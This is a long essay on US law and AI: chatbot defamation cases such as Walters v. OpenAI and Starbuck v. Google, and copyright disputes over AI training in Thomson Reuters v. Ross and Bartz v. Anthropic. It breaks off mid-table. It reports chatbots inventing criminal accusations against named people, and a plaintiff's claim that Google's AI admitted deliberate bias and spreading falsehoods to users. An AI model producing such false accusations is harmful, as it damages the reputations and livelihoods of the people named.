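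Sullivan also sued four Black ministers from Alabama, including Ralph Abernathy. The committee had listed them as supporters in the advertisement, and they testified that nobody had asked them. The verdict covered them too, and Alabama officials seized their cars to help pay it while the appeal was pending. Alabama officials had also filed eleven other libel suits against the Times, seeking a total of $5.6 million. As a repeat player, the Times therefore had reason to fight for a rule that would help it in those cases too.

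In *New York Times Co. v. Sullivan* (1964), the U.S. Supreme Court threw out the verdict against the newspaper and the ministers. A public official who sues over a false statement about his official conduct now has to prove "actual malice", which means that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. The term does not refer to ill will. The Court later explained that a speaker is reckless if he had serious doubts about the truth and went ahead anyway. The proof must be clear and convincing, a higher standard than in most civil cases. In 1967 the Court extended the rule to public figures, such as celebrities, who hold no office.

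Justice William Brennan's main reason for the rule was that critics who must prove every statement true may hold back even true ones, out of doubt that they can prove them or "fear of the expense of having to do so". Alabama Heritage's *New York Times v. Sullivan* quotes the passage. This reason applies more strongly to a minister than to a newspaper with lawyers on call, but the rule protects both. A federal appeals court wrote in 2017 that the Supreme Court wanted to give "reporters, commentators, bloggers, and tweeters" room to pursue the truth.

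Even with the actual malice rule, bloggers must still pay lawyers to defend them. In July 2026 a federal judge in Florida ended a $3.8 billion suit that Donald Trump's social media company had brought against the Washington Post. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the company lacked evidence strong enough for a jury to find actual malice. But the suit began in 2023, and a blogger facing the same claim would have needed a lawyer for three years or had to give in. Many states now have laws that let defendants end weak suits over public debate early and recover their legal fees. These laws probably help bloggers as much as the actual malice rule does.

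### The people who pay for the rule

Public officials and public figures lose defamation cases when they can show that a statement was false and damaging but not that the speaker knew or suspected it was false. Some of these people are powerful, but most courts treat ordinary police officers as public officials, and a person can become a public figure on one subject by joining a public argument about it.

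The Supreme Court limited the reach of Sullivan's standard in Gertz v. Robert Welch (1974). Elmer Gertz, a Chicago lawyer, represented the family of a young man a policeman had killed. A magazine published by Robert Welch's company falsely called Gertz a communist and implied that he had a criminal record. The Court held, five to four, that Gertz was a private person and did not have to meet that standard. It reasoned that private people have less access to the media to answer false statements and have not chosen public life.

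After the Gertz ruling, each state may set its own standard for private people, as long as it requires some fault by the speaker. Most states chose negligence, a failure to take reasonable care. The Court also ruled that private people who prove only negligence can recover for actual harm, including distress and lost reputation, but not presumed damages or punitive damages, which punish the defendant. In 1985 it dropped that limit for statements on matters that aren't of public concern. Gertz won $400,000 at a second trial in 1981, twelve years after he sued, and few private people could have kept a lawsuit going that long.

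### What ChatGPT wrote about Mark Walters

Mark Walters hosts two nationally syndicated radio programs about gun rights. In 2023 Frederick Riehl, a journalist for the website AmmoLand, was researching a suit by the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun rights group, against Washington State's attorney general. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025), a law firm's account of the ruling, Riehl pasted parts of the complaint into ChatGPT and got an accurate summary. He then gave it a link to the complaint. ChatGPT replied that it could not open links, but after several more tries it produced a summary in which the foundation accused its treasurer, Mark Walters, of embezzlement. The real suit had nothing to do with embezzlement.

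Riehl was on the foundation's board and already had a copy of the complaint. Within an hour and a half he knew that the summary was wrong, and he never published it. Walters sued OpenAI anyway. OpenAI's three requests for dismissal did not end the case, and it then asked for summary judgment, a ruling without trial. In May 2025 Judge Tracie Cason of a Georgia trial court ruled for the company on several separate grounds.

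Cason held first that the text was not defamatory, because a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken it as a statement of fact. Riehl knew from experience that ChatGPT made things up, and it had just told him that it could not read the document. OpenAI's terms also warned users to check its answers. Cason wrote that this ground was enough by itself, according to Bar and Bench's *US court dismisses defamation case against OpenAI over inaccurate ChatGPT response* (2025).

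Cason then found that OpenAI was not at fault. Walters had offered no evidence of what a careful company in OpenAI's position would have done, and had not rebutted an expert's testimony that OpenAI led the industry in reducing such errors. Walters argued that it was negligent to release a product known to invent facts. Cason replied that this would make an AI company liable for every mistake, however careful it had been. She also classed Walters as a public figure, at least on gun rights, because his program drew 1.2 million listeners for each 15-minute segment. He therefore had to prove actual malice, and he had no evidence that anyone at OpenAI could have known the answer would probably be false.

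The last ground was damages. Walters had admitted under oath that the text had not harmed him, which defeated any presumption of harm. He could not get punitive damages either, because he had not shown actual malice or asked OpenAI for a correction, as Georgia law requires. In Alabama sixty years earlier, a commissioner had won $500,000 even though no witness believed the accusations against him.

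### An unknown person whom others believe guilty

Walters was a poor test case for anyone with a real injury. Suppose a chatbot generates a false statement that a care worker was convicted of stealing from a patient, and a manager who was about to hire her believes it and hires somebody else. The table compares each of Cason's grounds with the care worker's case.

| Ground | What it depended on | Effect on the care worker |
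|---|---|---|
| Not a statement of fact | Riehl's knowledge, the warnings in his chat and OpenAI's general disclaimers | Weaker, unless a judge treats the general disclaimers as enough |
| No negligence | Walters's lack of evidence, and an expert he did not answer | Could defeat her too |
| No actual malice | Walters's prominence, and no sign that OpenAI knew | She need not prove it to recover her actual losses |
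| No actual harm | Walters's own admission | Does not apply if she can prove why she lost the job |
| No punitive damages | No request for a correction, and no actual malice | She would have to ask for a correction, and probably prove actual malice |

The disclaimers matter most for people in her position. If a standard warning means that no reasonable reader would believe an accusation, then no chatbot can defame anyone. The law professor Eric Goldman, who thought the suit a waste of time, pointed out in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* (2025) that this reading would end such litigation. Law360's *Talk Show Host Says OpenAI Can't Duck Ga. Defamation Suit* (2025) reported that Walters's lawyer had called OpenAI "the high-tech equivalent of the neighborhood gossip", who repeats a rumor after admitting it may be false. Libel law doesn't normally excuse people who repeat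 rumors with that kind of warning.

Cason's reasoning doesn't have to go that far, because she relied heavily on what Riehl himself knew. In *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, the London lawyer Nataly Tedone (2026) expects the disclaimer argument to weaken as people come to trust AI and stop checking its answers. That seems right, and the care worker could make Tedone's argument with her manager as the witness.

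The care worker would find negligence harder to prove, because she would need an expert to explain what a careful AI company does. Goldman noted that OpenAI, as the market leader, more or less sets the standard by which a court would judge it. A small competitor might not meet that standard, so the ruling could also put OpenAI's rivals at a disadvantage. A commentary by AEI, a Washington think tank, was more favorable, arguing that the ruling gives every company a reason to reduce errors. But a company that only has to match its industry has little reason to do better. The care worker's best argument would be that OpenAI failed to take a specific, cheap precaution, such as blocking claims that a named private person has a criminal record unless the system can link to a source.

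She would also have to find out what the chatbot wrote, and rejected applicants seldom learn why they were rejected. The chatbot may give a different answer when she checks, so she may be unable to prove what it wrote unless the manager kept a copy.

### Telling the company first

Actual malice depends on what a person believed when publishing a statement. When a chatbot writes one, nobody at the company has read it, so a public figure can almost never prove actual malice over the first false answer. Proof becomes easier if the public figure complains and the chatbot then repeats the false claim.

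Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist who campaigns against corporate diversity programs, has based his case on such complaints. In April 2025 he sued Meta, whose chatbot had falsely linked him to the riot at the US Capitol on January 6, 2021. Meta settled that August, and Starbuck agreed to advise the company on political bias in its AI. The settlement set no legal precedent, and a care worker with a similar complaint probably would not be offered an advisory role.

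Robert Starbuck sued Google in Delaware in October 2025 over 22 statements by its AI tools, including false reports that women had accused him of rape and that he had shot a man. Judge Adams denied Google's motion to dismiss on July 24, 2026, in *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*. Google had cited the ruling in *Walters v. OpenAI*, but Adams answered that Judge Cason had decided that case after discovery, with evidence before her, and that Delaware law doesn't require proof that a reader believed the statement. Google's disclaimers were not in the record, so Adams declined to rule on their effect.

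Starbuck had sent two letters to Google's legal department before any of the 22 statements appeared. Adams held that a company that knows of falsehoods and does nothing may be acting with actual malice, though Starbuck will eventually have to prove that the people responsible for the AI knew. His other evidence is weaker because it comes from a system that he says constantly lies about him. According to Starbuck, the AI's answers included claims that it had given false statements about him to 2,843,917 users and that its makers had deliberately biased it against people like him. Adams called the theory sensational but would not reject it before discovery. Brittain (2025), in *Google asks court to dismiss conservative influencer's AI defamation lawsuit*, reported for Reuters that Google says Starbuck misused its tools to produce the statements and has not named anyone the statements misled.

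The case was allowed to proceed in large part because Delaware requires a claim only to be conceivable to survive a motion to dismiss, a lower standard than federal courts apply. Google also agreed to assume, for this motion only, that AI output can be defamatory, so Adams did not decide that point. The case was still pending in September, when Clay Calvert discussed the theory about the AI's supposed confession in *Defamation by AI Hallucination* (2026).

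Other people can also strengthen a case by complaining, because a letter costs almost nothing. If the care worker sent one and the chatbot went on accusing her, she would have better evidence of negligence than Walters had. Complaining is still easier for famous people. When Starbuck first posted about the problem on X in 2023, tagging Google's chief executive, a Google employee contacted him the same day. But she could not fix it, and two months later she told him that she had resigned.

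If the care worker's state treats her as a private person, Sullivan's rule will not block her claim. When the accused is a public figure, however, the rule now protects companies whose software writes false accusations that no human critic chose to make. Brennan's concern partly applies to these companies, since one that was liable for every error might stop its chatbot from discussing politicians at all. But the concern is much weaker once a company knows that a particular accusation is false, because it can then block that accusation without restricting other discussion. Garcia v. Character Technologies raised the separate question of whether chatbot output counts as protected speech.

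### Customers who cancelled

Wolf River Electric, a solar installer in Minnesota, has the kind of injury that Walters lacked. Its customers read in Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above search results, that the state's attorney general had sued the company over deceptive sales practices, but no such suit existed. One customer cancelled a $150,000 contract in March 2025, even after the chief executive explained that the claim was false. The Star's *Who pays when AI is wrong?* (2025) reported that the company had tried to correct the results with Google's tools and failed.

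Wolf River sued that month in state court. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026) called Wolf River's case considerably stronger than earlier ones, because the company appears not to be a public figure and has evidence of lost sales. Google tried to move the case to federal court, where companies often expect better results, but missed the 30-day deadline. Wolf River's lawyers had written in March that the company lost $24.7 million in 2024, and Google did not act until June. In January 2026 a federal judge sent the case back to state court in Minnesota without ruling on the libel claim.

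A win for Wolf River would help other private plaintiffs legally, but most of them couldn't pay for the same case. American lawyers often represent injured people for a share of the winnings, commonly a third. A third of $24.7 million is about $8.2 million. If the care worker lost $20,000 in wages, a third of that would be under $7,000, which might not cover her expert witness.

Jeffery Battle, whose position was closer to hers, never got a ruling on his claim. Microsoft's Bing search engine had confused Battle, an Air Force veteran, with a convicted terrorist who had almost the same name. In 2024 a federal judge in Maryland sent his suit to private arbitration under Microsoft's terms of use, and an arbitrator's decision sets no precedent.

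Canada and Germany do not apply the American actual malice rule. Ashley MacIsaac, a Canadian fiddler, sued Google after an AI summary falsely identified him as a sex offender and he lost a concert, according to the OECD's *Canadian Musician Sues Google Over AI-Generated Defamation* (2026). In Munich, two publishing companies complained that AI Overviews had invented links between them and fraudulent schemes. ASIS International (2026) reported that Google did not correct the summaries after a formal demand. The court ruled against Google, which is contesting the decision. German courts can order a publisher to stop repeating a falsehood even without proof that the publisher was careless. Someone who lost a job to a false accusation may need that order more than damages, because the next employer could ask the same chatbot.

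## Thomson Reuters v. Ross: a publisher's win over a start-up that had closed

Most of the early suits against AI companies are about copyright, which lets the owner of a text, picture or recording control who copies it. The companies' main defense in the United States is fair use, which allows some copying without the owner's permission. In September 2026 a federal appeals court decided for the first time whether that defense covered a case of AI training. Thomson Reuters, which owns the legal database Westlaw, had sued Ross Intelligence, which closed its rival product in 2021.

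### Four factors and no formula

Judges developed fair use from the 1840s onward, and Congress put it into the Copyright Act in 1976. Section 107 of the Act gives examples, such as criticism, news reporting and research, and lists four factors that courts must weigh.

One factor is the purpose of the copying, including whether the copier hoped to make money. On this factor, judges since a 1994 Supreme Court ruling on a rap parody have mostly asked whether a use is transformative, meaning that it has a new purpose or character and doesn't simply replace the original. The second is the nature of the work, because copyright protects a novel more strongly than a factual report. The third is the amount copied. The last is market effect, which covers lost sales and harm to any market the owner might reasonably enter later.

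A reviewer who quotes two paragraphs of a novel to criticize it has a strong defense, while someone who sells photocopies of the whole book has none. Most disputes fall between the two, and courts have no formula for weighing the factors. The copier has to prove the defense, usually years after the copying. If the defense fails, the copier can owe up to $30,000 for each registered work, or up to $150,000 if the infringement was willful.

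### Where Ross got its questions

Court opinions are public, and anyone may copy them, but they are long and hard to search. Westlaw's editors write headnotes, which are short statements of the points of law in an opinion. Headnotes appear above the opinion and link to the relevant passages. Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026), writing for the appeals court in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, described the editors' instructions. Editors try to keep each headnote under 800 characters and generally follow the court's own language, but a headnote has to make sense to a reader who hasn't seen the opinion.

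Three computer science students at the University of Toronto founded Ross after entering an IBM competition. Their search engine let a lawyer type a question in plain language and get back relevant passages from about ten million court opinions. It did not write its own answers.

The software needed examples of which passages answered which questions. Ross hired LegalEase Solutions, which wrote about 25,000 memos, each with a legal question and four to six passages labeled great, good, topical or irrelevant. The writers based thousands of the questions on headnotes written by Westlaw's editors. If a headnote read, "A tenant's silence is not consent to a rent increase," the memo would ask whether a tenant's silence is consent to a rent increase, and the "great" passage would most often be the one that Westlaw had linked to that headnote.

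Ross had asked for a license, but Thomson Reuters refused because Ross was a competitor, the ABA Journal reported. Thomson Reuters sued in 2020. Ross shut down its platform the next year, citing the cost of the lawsuit, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters’ Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026), a reprinted Reuters report. Ross's lawyers kept defending the case for five more years.

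### Two rulings for Thomson Reuters

Stephanos Bibas, an appeals judge sitting temporarily as a trial judge in Delaware, left the fair use question to a jury in 2023. He changed his mind in February 2025. Bibas (2025) wrote in *Thomson Reuters Enter. Ctr. GmbH v. Ross Intel. Inc.* that "a wise man knows when he is wrong" and granted Thomson Reuters most of the summary judgment it wanted.

That ruling covered 2,243 of the 21,787 headnotes in the suit and left the rest for trial. Bibas started from 2,830 headnotes that Ross's own expert had identified as closely resembling questions in the memos. He compared the texts himself and found 2,243 for which no reasonable juror could doubt the copying. He felt qualified to compare them because, as the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit quotes him, "I am myself an ordinary user of Westlaw headnotes." Few judges would know a plaintiff's novel or song as well.

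At the parties' request, he let Ross appeal before any trial. The Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, affirmed on September 29, 2026. It held first that the headnotes were original enough for copyright, a standard that requires only a small creative choice. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) criticized the court's treatment of merger, the doctrine that copyright does not protect wording when an idea can be put in only a few ways. The group, which represents authors who want their work to circulate widely, has a point about short statements of law, since a rule such as "silence is not consent" can be written in only a few ways. The court limited the problem by leaving open whether a headnote that copies a judge's words exactly has any protection.

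The two courts then weighed the fair use factors and disagreed about the amount copied.

| Factor | Bibas, February 2025 | Third Circuit, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Favored Thomson Reuters, because Ross was building a competing product | Favored Thomson Reuters, for the same reason |
| Nature of the work | Favored Ross, because headnotes are not very creative | Slightly favored Ross, because headnotes are published and largely factual |
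| Amount copied | Favored Ross, because its users never saw a headnote | Favored Thomson Reuters, because Ross took more than it needed |
| Market effect | Favored Thomson Reuters, because Ross meant to replace Westlaw and might also harm a market for training data | Favored Thomson Reuters, because Ross was building a substitute for Westlaw |

The consultant Markus Brinsa (2026) describes the appeals court's reasoning in *Fair Use Looks Past the Model*. Ross argued that its use of the headnotes was new because Westlaw shows them to lawyers, while Ross only fed them to a machine. The judges focused on the machine's purpose, which was to help people find the law. Westlaw uses headnotes for the same purpose, so they called Ross's use "minimally transformative, at best".

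Ross also relied on cases in which courts had allowed programmers to copy software to make other software work with it. The judges replied that those programmers had no other way to make the programs work together, while Ross could have written its own questions from ten million free opinions. They said Ross had used the headnotes because they were quicker, and that "ease is not a justification for copying".

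On the amount copied, Ross pointed out that it had taken only 0.08% of Westlaw's 28 million headnotes. That percentage roughly matches all 21,787 headnotes in the suit, of which the ruling covered 2,243. The judges still ruled against Ross, partly because they treated each headnote as a complete work. Taking only a tiny part of a large database therefore doesn't help a copier that takes whole items.

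At the argument in June, Ross's lawyer told the judges that Bibas's ruling put "the core technology of the AI revolution" in question, according to the Third Circuit (2026) transcript. Montgomery-Reeves answered that the dispute was "no more than an ordinary copyright case". She also noted that Ross's AI was not generative and could only return existing text. Bibas had made the same distinction, and Jenner & Block's *Court Decides that Use of Copyrighted Works in AI Training* quotes him as writing that "only non-generative AI is before me today".

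Thomson Reuters itself had asked for a narrow ruling. Practice Source's *Thomson Reuters blasts appeal in dispute over Westlaw copying* describes a brief in which the company told the court not to address every kind of AI training and accepted that some training might be fair use. This was probably good strategy, since judges find a small request easier to grant. The company also trained its own AI search function on the headnotes and sells other AI products, so a rule against all unlicensed training could have restricted it too.

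### The facts that made Ross unusual

Trial courts in the Third Circuit must now reject a fair use defense when a company copies a rival's editorial text to train a product meant to replace the rival's. The circuit includes only three states, but one is Delaware, where many American companies are incorporated and can be sued, so the rule reaches many companies based elsewhere. How far the reasoning extends to other AI companies depends on how closely they resemble Ross.

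Some unusual features made Ross an easy defendant to beat. It advertised against Westlaw by name, its executives hoped to replace Westlaw, and some law firms did switch. The law professor Matthew Sag (2025), in *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)*, singled out this direct competition as what set Ross apart from chatbot makers. A novelist suing an AI company usually can't point to an advertisement urging readers to stop buying her books. According to Brinsa, the court also recounts in a footnote that Ross tried to get into Westlaw with a law-firm investor's password after learning that doing so would break Westlaw's terms, and that one employee posed as a lawyer in solo practice. Judges are supposed to decide on the four factors, but Frederick Schauer's worry about vivid facts seems justified here.

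Other unusual features of the case should have helped Ross. Kyle Jahner (2026) noted before the argument, in *First AI Copyright Appeal's Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue*, that the copied text was not very creative and that the AI did not generate anything. Headnotes are among the most factual writing that copyright protects, and Ross's customers never saw one. If a defendant can lose on those facts, a company could be in a worse position on both points if it trains on novels and its chatbot sometimes repeats passages from them. Kevin Madigan (2026) drew a similar conclusion in *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, written for the Copyright Alliance, a rightsholders' group.

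His conclusion seems too strong on the purpose factor, which mattered most to the ruling. Ross's product did the same job as Westlaw. A chatbot that writes emails and computer code competes only a little with any single book, and its maker can say that it needs more text than anyone could write from scratch, whereas Ross had a free alternative. But the judges also refused to treat training as a purpose in itself, and that reasoning would apply to any company whose finished product does the same job as the works it learned from, such as a song generator or an AI news service. Lawyers expect parties in the pending AI suits to test the ruling almost immediately, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*.

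Ross's closure made no difference to the legal test, but it changed who had a stake in the outcome. Thomson Reuters is a repeat player in Marc Galanter's sense and can use the ruling against every later rival. Ross had no customers left and no future products to protect. It still had capable lawyers from a large firm, and in the *Brief of Amici Curiae Next-Generation Legal Research and Technology Platforms* (2025), newer legal research companies backed it and attacked Bibas's treatment of the market factor. The brief spoke for people who will have to live with the rule, but Ross no longer had a product that might have shown the judges what cheaper or better legal research looked like.

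Those newer companies now have to write their own training questions or find a publisher willing to sell. Their customers may pay somewhat more as a result, but Ross's prices had been "in line with" Westlaw's, so it is hard to say how much the public lost. Anyone who owns the copyright in short factual writing can use the rule, including a small trade newsletter. The people who wrote the headnotes cannot, because their employer owns the copyright.

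### Licenses that turn into law

In his 2007 article *Risk Aversion and Rights Accretion in Intellectual Property Law*, the law professor James Gibson described a way for copyright to expand without a new statute or a planned test case. He called it doctrinal feedback.

Fair use is vague, and a court decides whether it applies only after the copying has happened. The penalties are severe, and the people who have to approve a project, such as film studios and publishers, can lose a lot of money if it goes wrong. They therefore buy a license even when they probably don't need one, and as more companies do so, paying becomes the custom. When a company that didn't pay is sued, the judge asks whether its copying harmed the owner's market. The owner points to the licenses it has sold and counts the missing fee as harm. The judge agrees and rejects the fair use defense, which gives the next cautious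 company more reason to buy a license.

An example with invented numbers shows why a company might reasonably pay for a license that it probably doesn't need. A small company wants to train a search tool on a publisher's summaries, and its lawyer thinks a fair use defense would succeed 80% of the time. The company estimates a 50% chance of a lawsuit, which would cost $1 million to defend and another $2 million if the company lost. Going ahead without a license has an expected cost of 0.5 × ($1 million + 0.2 × $2 million) = $700,000. If the publisher charges $300,000 for a license, the company should pay. It should pay even if it is certain to win, because the expected cost of the lawsuit would still be 0.5 × $1 million = $500,000.

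Now suppose that thirty companies have made the same calculation and bought licenses, and a judge treats those licenses as proof of a market. If that cuts the chance of a successful defense to 50%, the next company's expected cost rises to 0.5 × ($1 million + 0.5 × $2 million) = $1 million, and the publisher can raise its price. Yet none of the thirty thought they were infringing, and they bought licenses mostly to avoid legal fees.

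In American Geophysical Union v. Texaco (1994), the federal appeals court in New York ruled against an oil company whose scientists photocopied journal articles, partly because publishers had set up a clearinghouse that sold permission to copy. A dissenting judge objected that this was circular, since the publishers were entitled to the fees only if the copying was not fair use. The majority tried to limit the circularity by counting only markets that were "traditional, reasonable, or likely to be developed".

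The same court added a stronger limit in Bill Graham Archives v. Dorling Kindersley (2006). A publisher had tried to license Grateful Dead concert posters for an illustrated history of the band, failed to agree on a price and printed small versions anyway. The court ruled for the publisher, holding that an owner can't claim lost fees for a transformative use and that someone who offers to pay can still claim fair use. In June 2025, two California judges found that Anthropic and Meta had made fair use of books in training their AI. Both likewise refused to count the fees that authors said they had lost from licensing their books as training data.

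#### Did it happen to Ross?

Bibas's ruling fits Gibson's argument but goes further in one way. Because Ross had to prove fair use, Bibas counted it against Ross that the company had not shown there was no potential market for licensing training data, as Skadden's *Court Reverses Itself in AI Training Data Case* (2025) explains. Gibson's process requires cautious buyers to create a market before a court recognizes it. Under Bibas's approach, the owner doesn't need to have sold any licenses, because the start-up has to prove that a market would not appear.

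The appeals court's reasoning is less worrying. According to Brinsa, it decided the market factor against Ross because the company was building a substitute in Westlaw's own market. On that reasoning, Ross would lose even if nobody had ever sold permission to train an AI. Lost training fees were at most an extra reason for the result, which later courts can more easily set aside.

*US Third Circuit zeroes in on fair use, not copyrightability* (Ritti and Whitford, 2026) reports that the June hearing mostly concerned substitution and transformative use but also touched on lost licensing revenue. Sterne Kessler's *Third Circuit Probes Fair Use in Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence* describes an argument that Ross had proved a market existed by paying a third party for training material after Thomson Reuters refused it a license. Ross denied this. Gibson feared this kind of argument, since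 it would turn any payment for training data into evidence against the payer.

The case is also a poor example of his process because Ross asked for a license and Thomson Reuters refused, whereas his process involves cautious companies paying for something they could have had for free. If a rightsholder will not sell to competitors at any price, the rule keeps them out, and no custom of paying can develop between them.

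The ruling makes Gibson's process more likely to start, because it gives AI companies in other industries a reason to buy licenses, even if their products don't replace the works they train on. Those licenses will be in evidence when a court hears a case where the product is a less obvious substitute than Ross's was.

#### The rightsholders' reply

Rightsholders say that a market in which people actually pay is not circular. Supporters of Thomson Reuters told the Third Circuit that a market for text to train AI already exists and is growing. OpenAI has paid the Associated Press and News Corp for their archives, and The New York Times, which is suing OpenAI, has licensed its articles to Amazon. If one company pays for a work and its rival takes it for free, the owner loses money, and in a sense the company that paid does too. Section 107 also refers to the "potential market" for a work, so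 Congress meant judges to consider more than the sales an owner has already made. The US Copyright Office largely agreed in a May 2025 report, which concluded that available or feasible licensing weighs against fair use.

Much of this is persuasive. The companies that signed the biggest deals have excellent lawyers and plenty of money for a court fight, so it would be odd to call them frightened. But they often paid for more than permission to train. A news archive comes in a clean format with new articles every day, and some contracts let a chatbot show the text to users. A judge who treats the whole price as the value of a training license will overstate the harm. The judge should also check when each license was signed, because one signed before any lawsuit is better evidence of what training data is worth than one signed to end a suit.

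Refusals to license are harder to fit into the rightsholders' argument. Thomson Reuters did not lose a fee from Ross, because it would not have accepted one. An owner may lawfully stay out of a market, but the injury is then competition, not lost licensing income. The appeals court's focus on substitution describes what happened more accurately.

A strong rule on licensing markets mainly rewards owners of large collections, unless someone can negotiate for small owners as a group. An AI company can sign one contract with a publisher that owns a million articles. It will rarely negotiate with a retired nurse who has written two hundred posts about wound care, because the negotiation would cost more than her posts are worth.

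### Defendants who could wait

Large rightsholders have also brought suits that ended in rules the public could use. Universal and Disney sued Sony in 1976 over the Betamax, an early home video recorder, arguing that Sony was responsible for its customers' copying. They also sued one home user, who had agreed to take part and from whom they wanted no money. Sony won at trial and lost on appeal, and the Supreme Court heard arguments twice.

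In Sony v. Universal (1984), the Supreme Court ruled five to four that recording a television program at home to watch it later is fair use, and that a company may sell a copying device that has substantial lawful uses. The Court relied partly on the fact that some programmers didn't mind home taping, including Fred Rogers, who was glad that families could tape his children's show. People with recorders could benefit from the ruling without hiring a lawyer, because nobody had a reason to sue them anymore.

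The four dissenters made an early version of the licensing argument. Justice Harry Blackmun wrote that people who bought recorders and tapes were plainly willing to pay to watch at a convenient time, and that most would probably pay the studios a royalty too. He thought the copying had deprived the studios of that market. If one more justice had agreed, the defense would have failed because of harm to a market that had never existed.

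Google began scanning library books in 2004 and eventually copied more than twenty million, most of them without permission. People could search the full text but see only snippets of a few lines. The Authors Guild and several writers sued in 2005. In 2008 the parties agreed to a $125 million settlement that would have let Google sell access to many of the books. Judge Denny Chin rejected it in 2011, partly because it would have given Google alone the rights to books whose owners nobody could find.

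After rejecting the settlement, Chin ruled in 2013 that the scanning was fair use, and the appeals court in New York agreed in Authors Guild v. Google (2015). Judge Pierre Leval reasoned that a search tool tells people about books without replacing them, and that Google had designed the snippets so that nobody could piece together a useful copy. The authors argued that they had lost the chance to license their books for search, but Leval answered that copyright gives them no right to charge for information about a book. The ruling helps libraries and researchers who want to make searchable copies of their own collections, whereas the settlement would have helped only Google.

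Ross relied on the Google ruling, but the Third Circuit found the cases different because Google's tool could send readers to buy a book, while Ross wanted lawyers to leave Westlaw. Even so, a start-up could cite a precedent that had taken Google a decade to win.

Sony and Google could both afford to keep selling their products while the suits went on, and both needed a rule that happened to suit the public. A ten-year defense would have put most companies out of business, and Ross closed after about a year. Still, the facts of the case explain Ross's loss better than its lack of money does. Google's money would not have saved it if it had sold complete books to readers who would otherwise have bought them from the publisher. Money did give Sony and Google time, during which millions of people came to rely on the products and judges could see how people used them.

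The Third Circuit has also ruled for a company much smaller than either. In April 2026, it upheld a decision that UpCodes, a for-profit website, was likely to win on fair use after a nonprofit sued it for publishing technical standards that governments had adopted into law. According to Justia's *U.S. 3rd Circuit Court of Appeals Opinion Summaries*, the trial judge found that the site gave the public access to the law and that the evidence of market harm was "at best equivocal". The ruling came at an early stage, and UpCodes could still lose. Ross's lawyer began the June argument by asking the judges to apply that decision to Ross. But people have to obey the standards UpCodes published and can't reword them, while a headnote is one company's description of a law that Ross could have read for itself.

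## Bartz v. Anthropic: a class of authors, a ruling and a $1.5 billion settlement

In August 2024 three authors sued Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, for copying their books without permission. They asked to represent everyone whose books Anthropic had copied, whereas Thomson Reuters had sued Ross only on its own behalf. The case ended in July 2026 with a $1.5 billion settlement, the largest ever in a copyright class action. Only the owners of some 480,000 books could claim a share of the money, but any AI company can cite the trial judge's earlier ruling that training an AI on books is fair use.

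### Seven million files

Fortune's *Anthropic to pay authors $1.5 billion over pirated books* (2026) describes the lead plaintiff, Andrea Bartz, as a bestselling thriller novelist. The other two, Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson, write nonfiction. All three received royalties from their publishers and had sold film options on their books.

Judge William Alsup of the US District Court for the Northern District of California described how Anthropic had built its book collection in his *Order on Fair Use* (2025). In early 2021 a co-founder downloaded Books3, a set of 196,640 pirated books. That June he downloaded at least five million more files from the pirate library Library Genesis (LibGen). In July 2022 the company downloaded at least two million from another, the Pirate Library Mirror (PiLiMi). Anthropic could have bought books, but preferred to avoid what its chief executive, Dario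 Amodei, called a "legal/practice/business slog".

Anthropic later grew uneasy about training on pirated books, and in 2024 it hired Tom Turvey, who had run partnerships for Google's book-scanning project. Turvey sent an email or two to large publishers about licenses and let the conversations lapse. His team then bought millions of printed books, many of them secondhand. Contractors cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw the paper away. Anthropic also kept the pirated files in a general research library that it meant to maintain forever.

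### One library, three rulings

Anthropic asked for summary judgment, arguing that it had copied the books for a single purpose, to train its AI. Alsup disagreed, and on June 23, 2025, he ruled separately on the training, the scanning of bought books and the pirated library.

Alsup found the training "quintessentially transformative" and therefore fair. He accepted for the sake of argument that the AI had memorized the authors' books almost word for word, but this didn't change the result, because other software stood between the AI and its users, and the authors never alleged that Claude had given anyone a copy of their work. He compared the training to a person who reads good books, remembers them and writes better as a result. The authors also predicted a flood of competing books written with AI. Alsup assumed they were right, but said they might as well complain about teaching schoolchildren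 to write well. He added that authors whose words did appear in Claude's answers would have a different case and could still sue.

Alsup found that the scanning was fair use for a narrower reason. Anthropic had paid for each printed book and destroyed it when making the digital copy, so it never had more copies than it had bought. He also held that copyright does not entitle the authors to a higher price for a digital format.

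Alsup ruled that the pirated library was not fair use. Anthropic argued that the downloads were a step toward training, but it had kept books that it had decided never to train on. Alsup doubted that any company could justify pirating a book it could have bought, even if it trained on the file at once and then deleted it. He didn't have to decide that point because Anthropic had kept the files. He ordered a trial over the pirated copies and the damages.

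### Who counted as an author

On July 17 Alsup let the case go forward as a class action. Without a class action, he wrote in the court's *Order on Class Certification* (2025), "there will likely be no action at all". Anthropic objected that some writers and academics like and use AI. Alsup answered that they could leave the class and let the company have their books for free. When Anthropic also warned of "ruinous" damages, he replied that the law can't work on the principle that "as the scope of copying grows, so does the impunity".

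Members of the class had to own the exclusive right to reproduce a book, or to earn royalties from a publisher that held it. The book had to meet four conditions:

- Anthropic had downloaded it from LibGen or PiLiMi.
- It had an ISBN, the standard number for published books, or an ASIN, the number Amazon gives to items it sells.
- Someone had registered it with the US Copyright Office within five years of its first publication.
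- The registration also came before Anthropic downloaded the book, or within three months of its first publication.

When the parties settled, Alsup limited the class to books on a fixed list, the Works List. The class definition excluded Anthropic's directors, officers and employees, as well as staff of federal agencies and the trial court.

The numbers let the lawyers match millions of files to real books. Courts presume that a copyright is valid if it was registered within five years. Under the Copyright Act, only owners who meet the last condition can claim statutory damages, which are fixed by law and don't require proof of loss. The table applies the definition to invented examples.

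| Work | In the class? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
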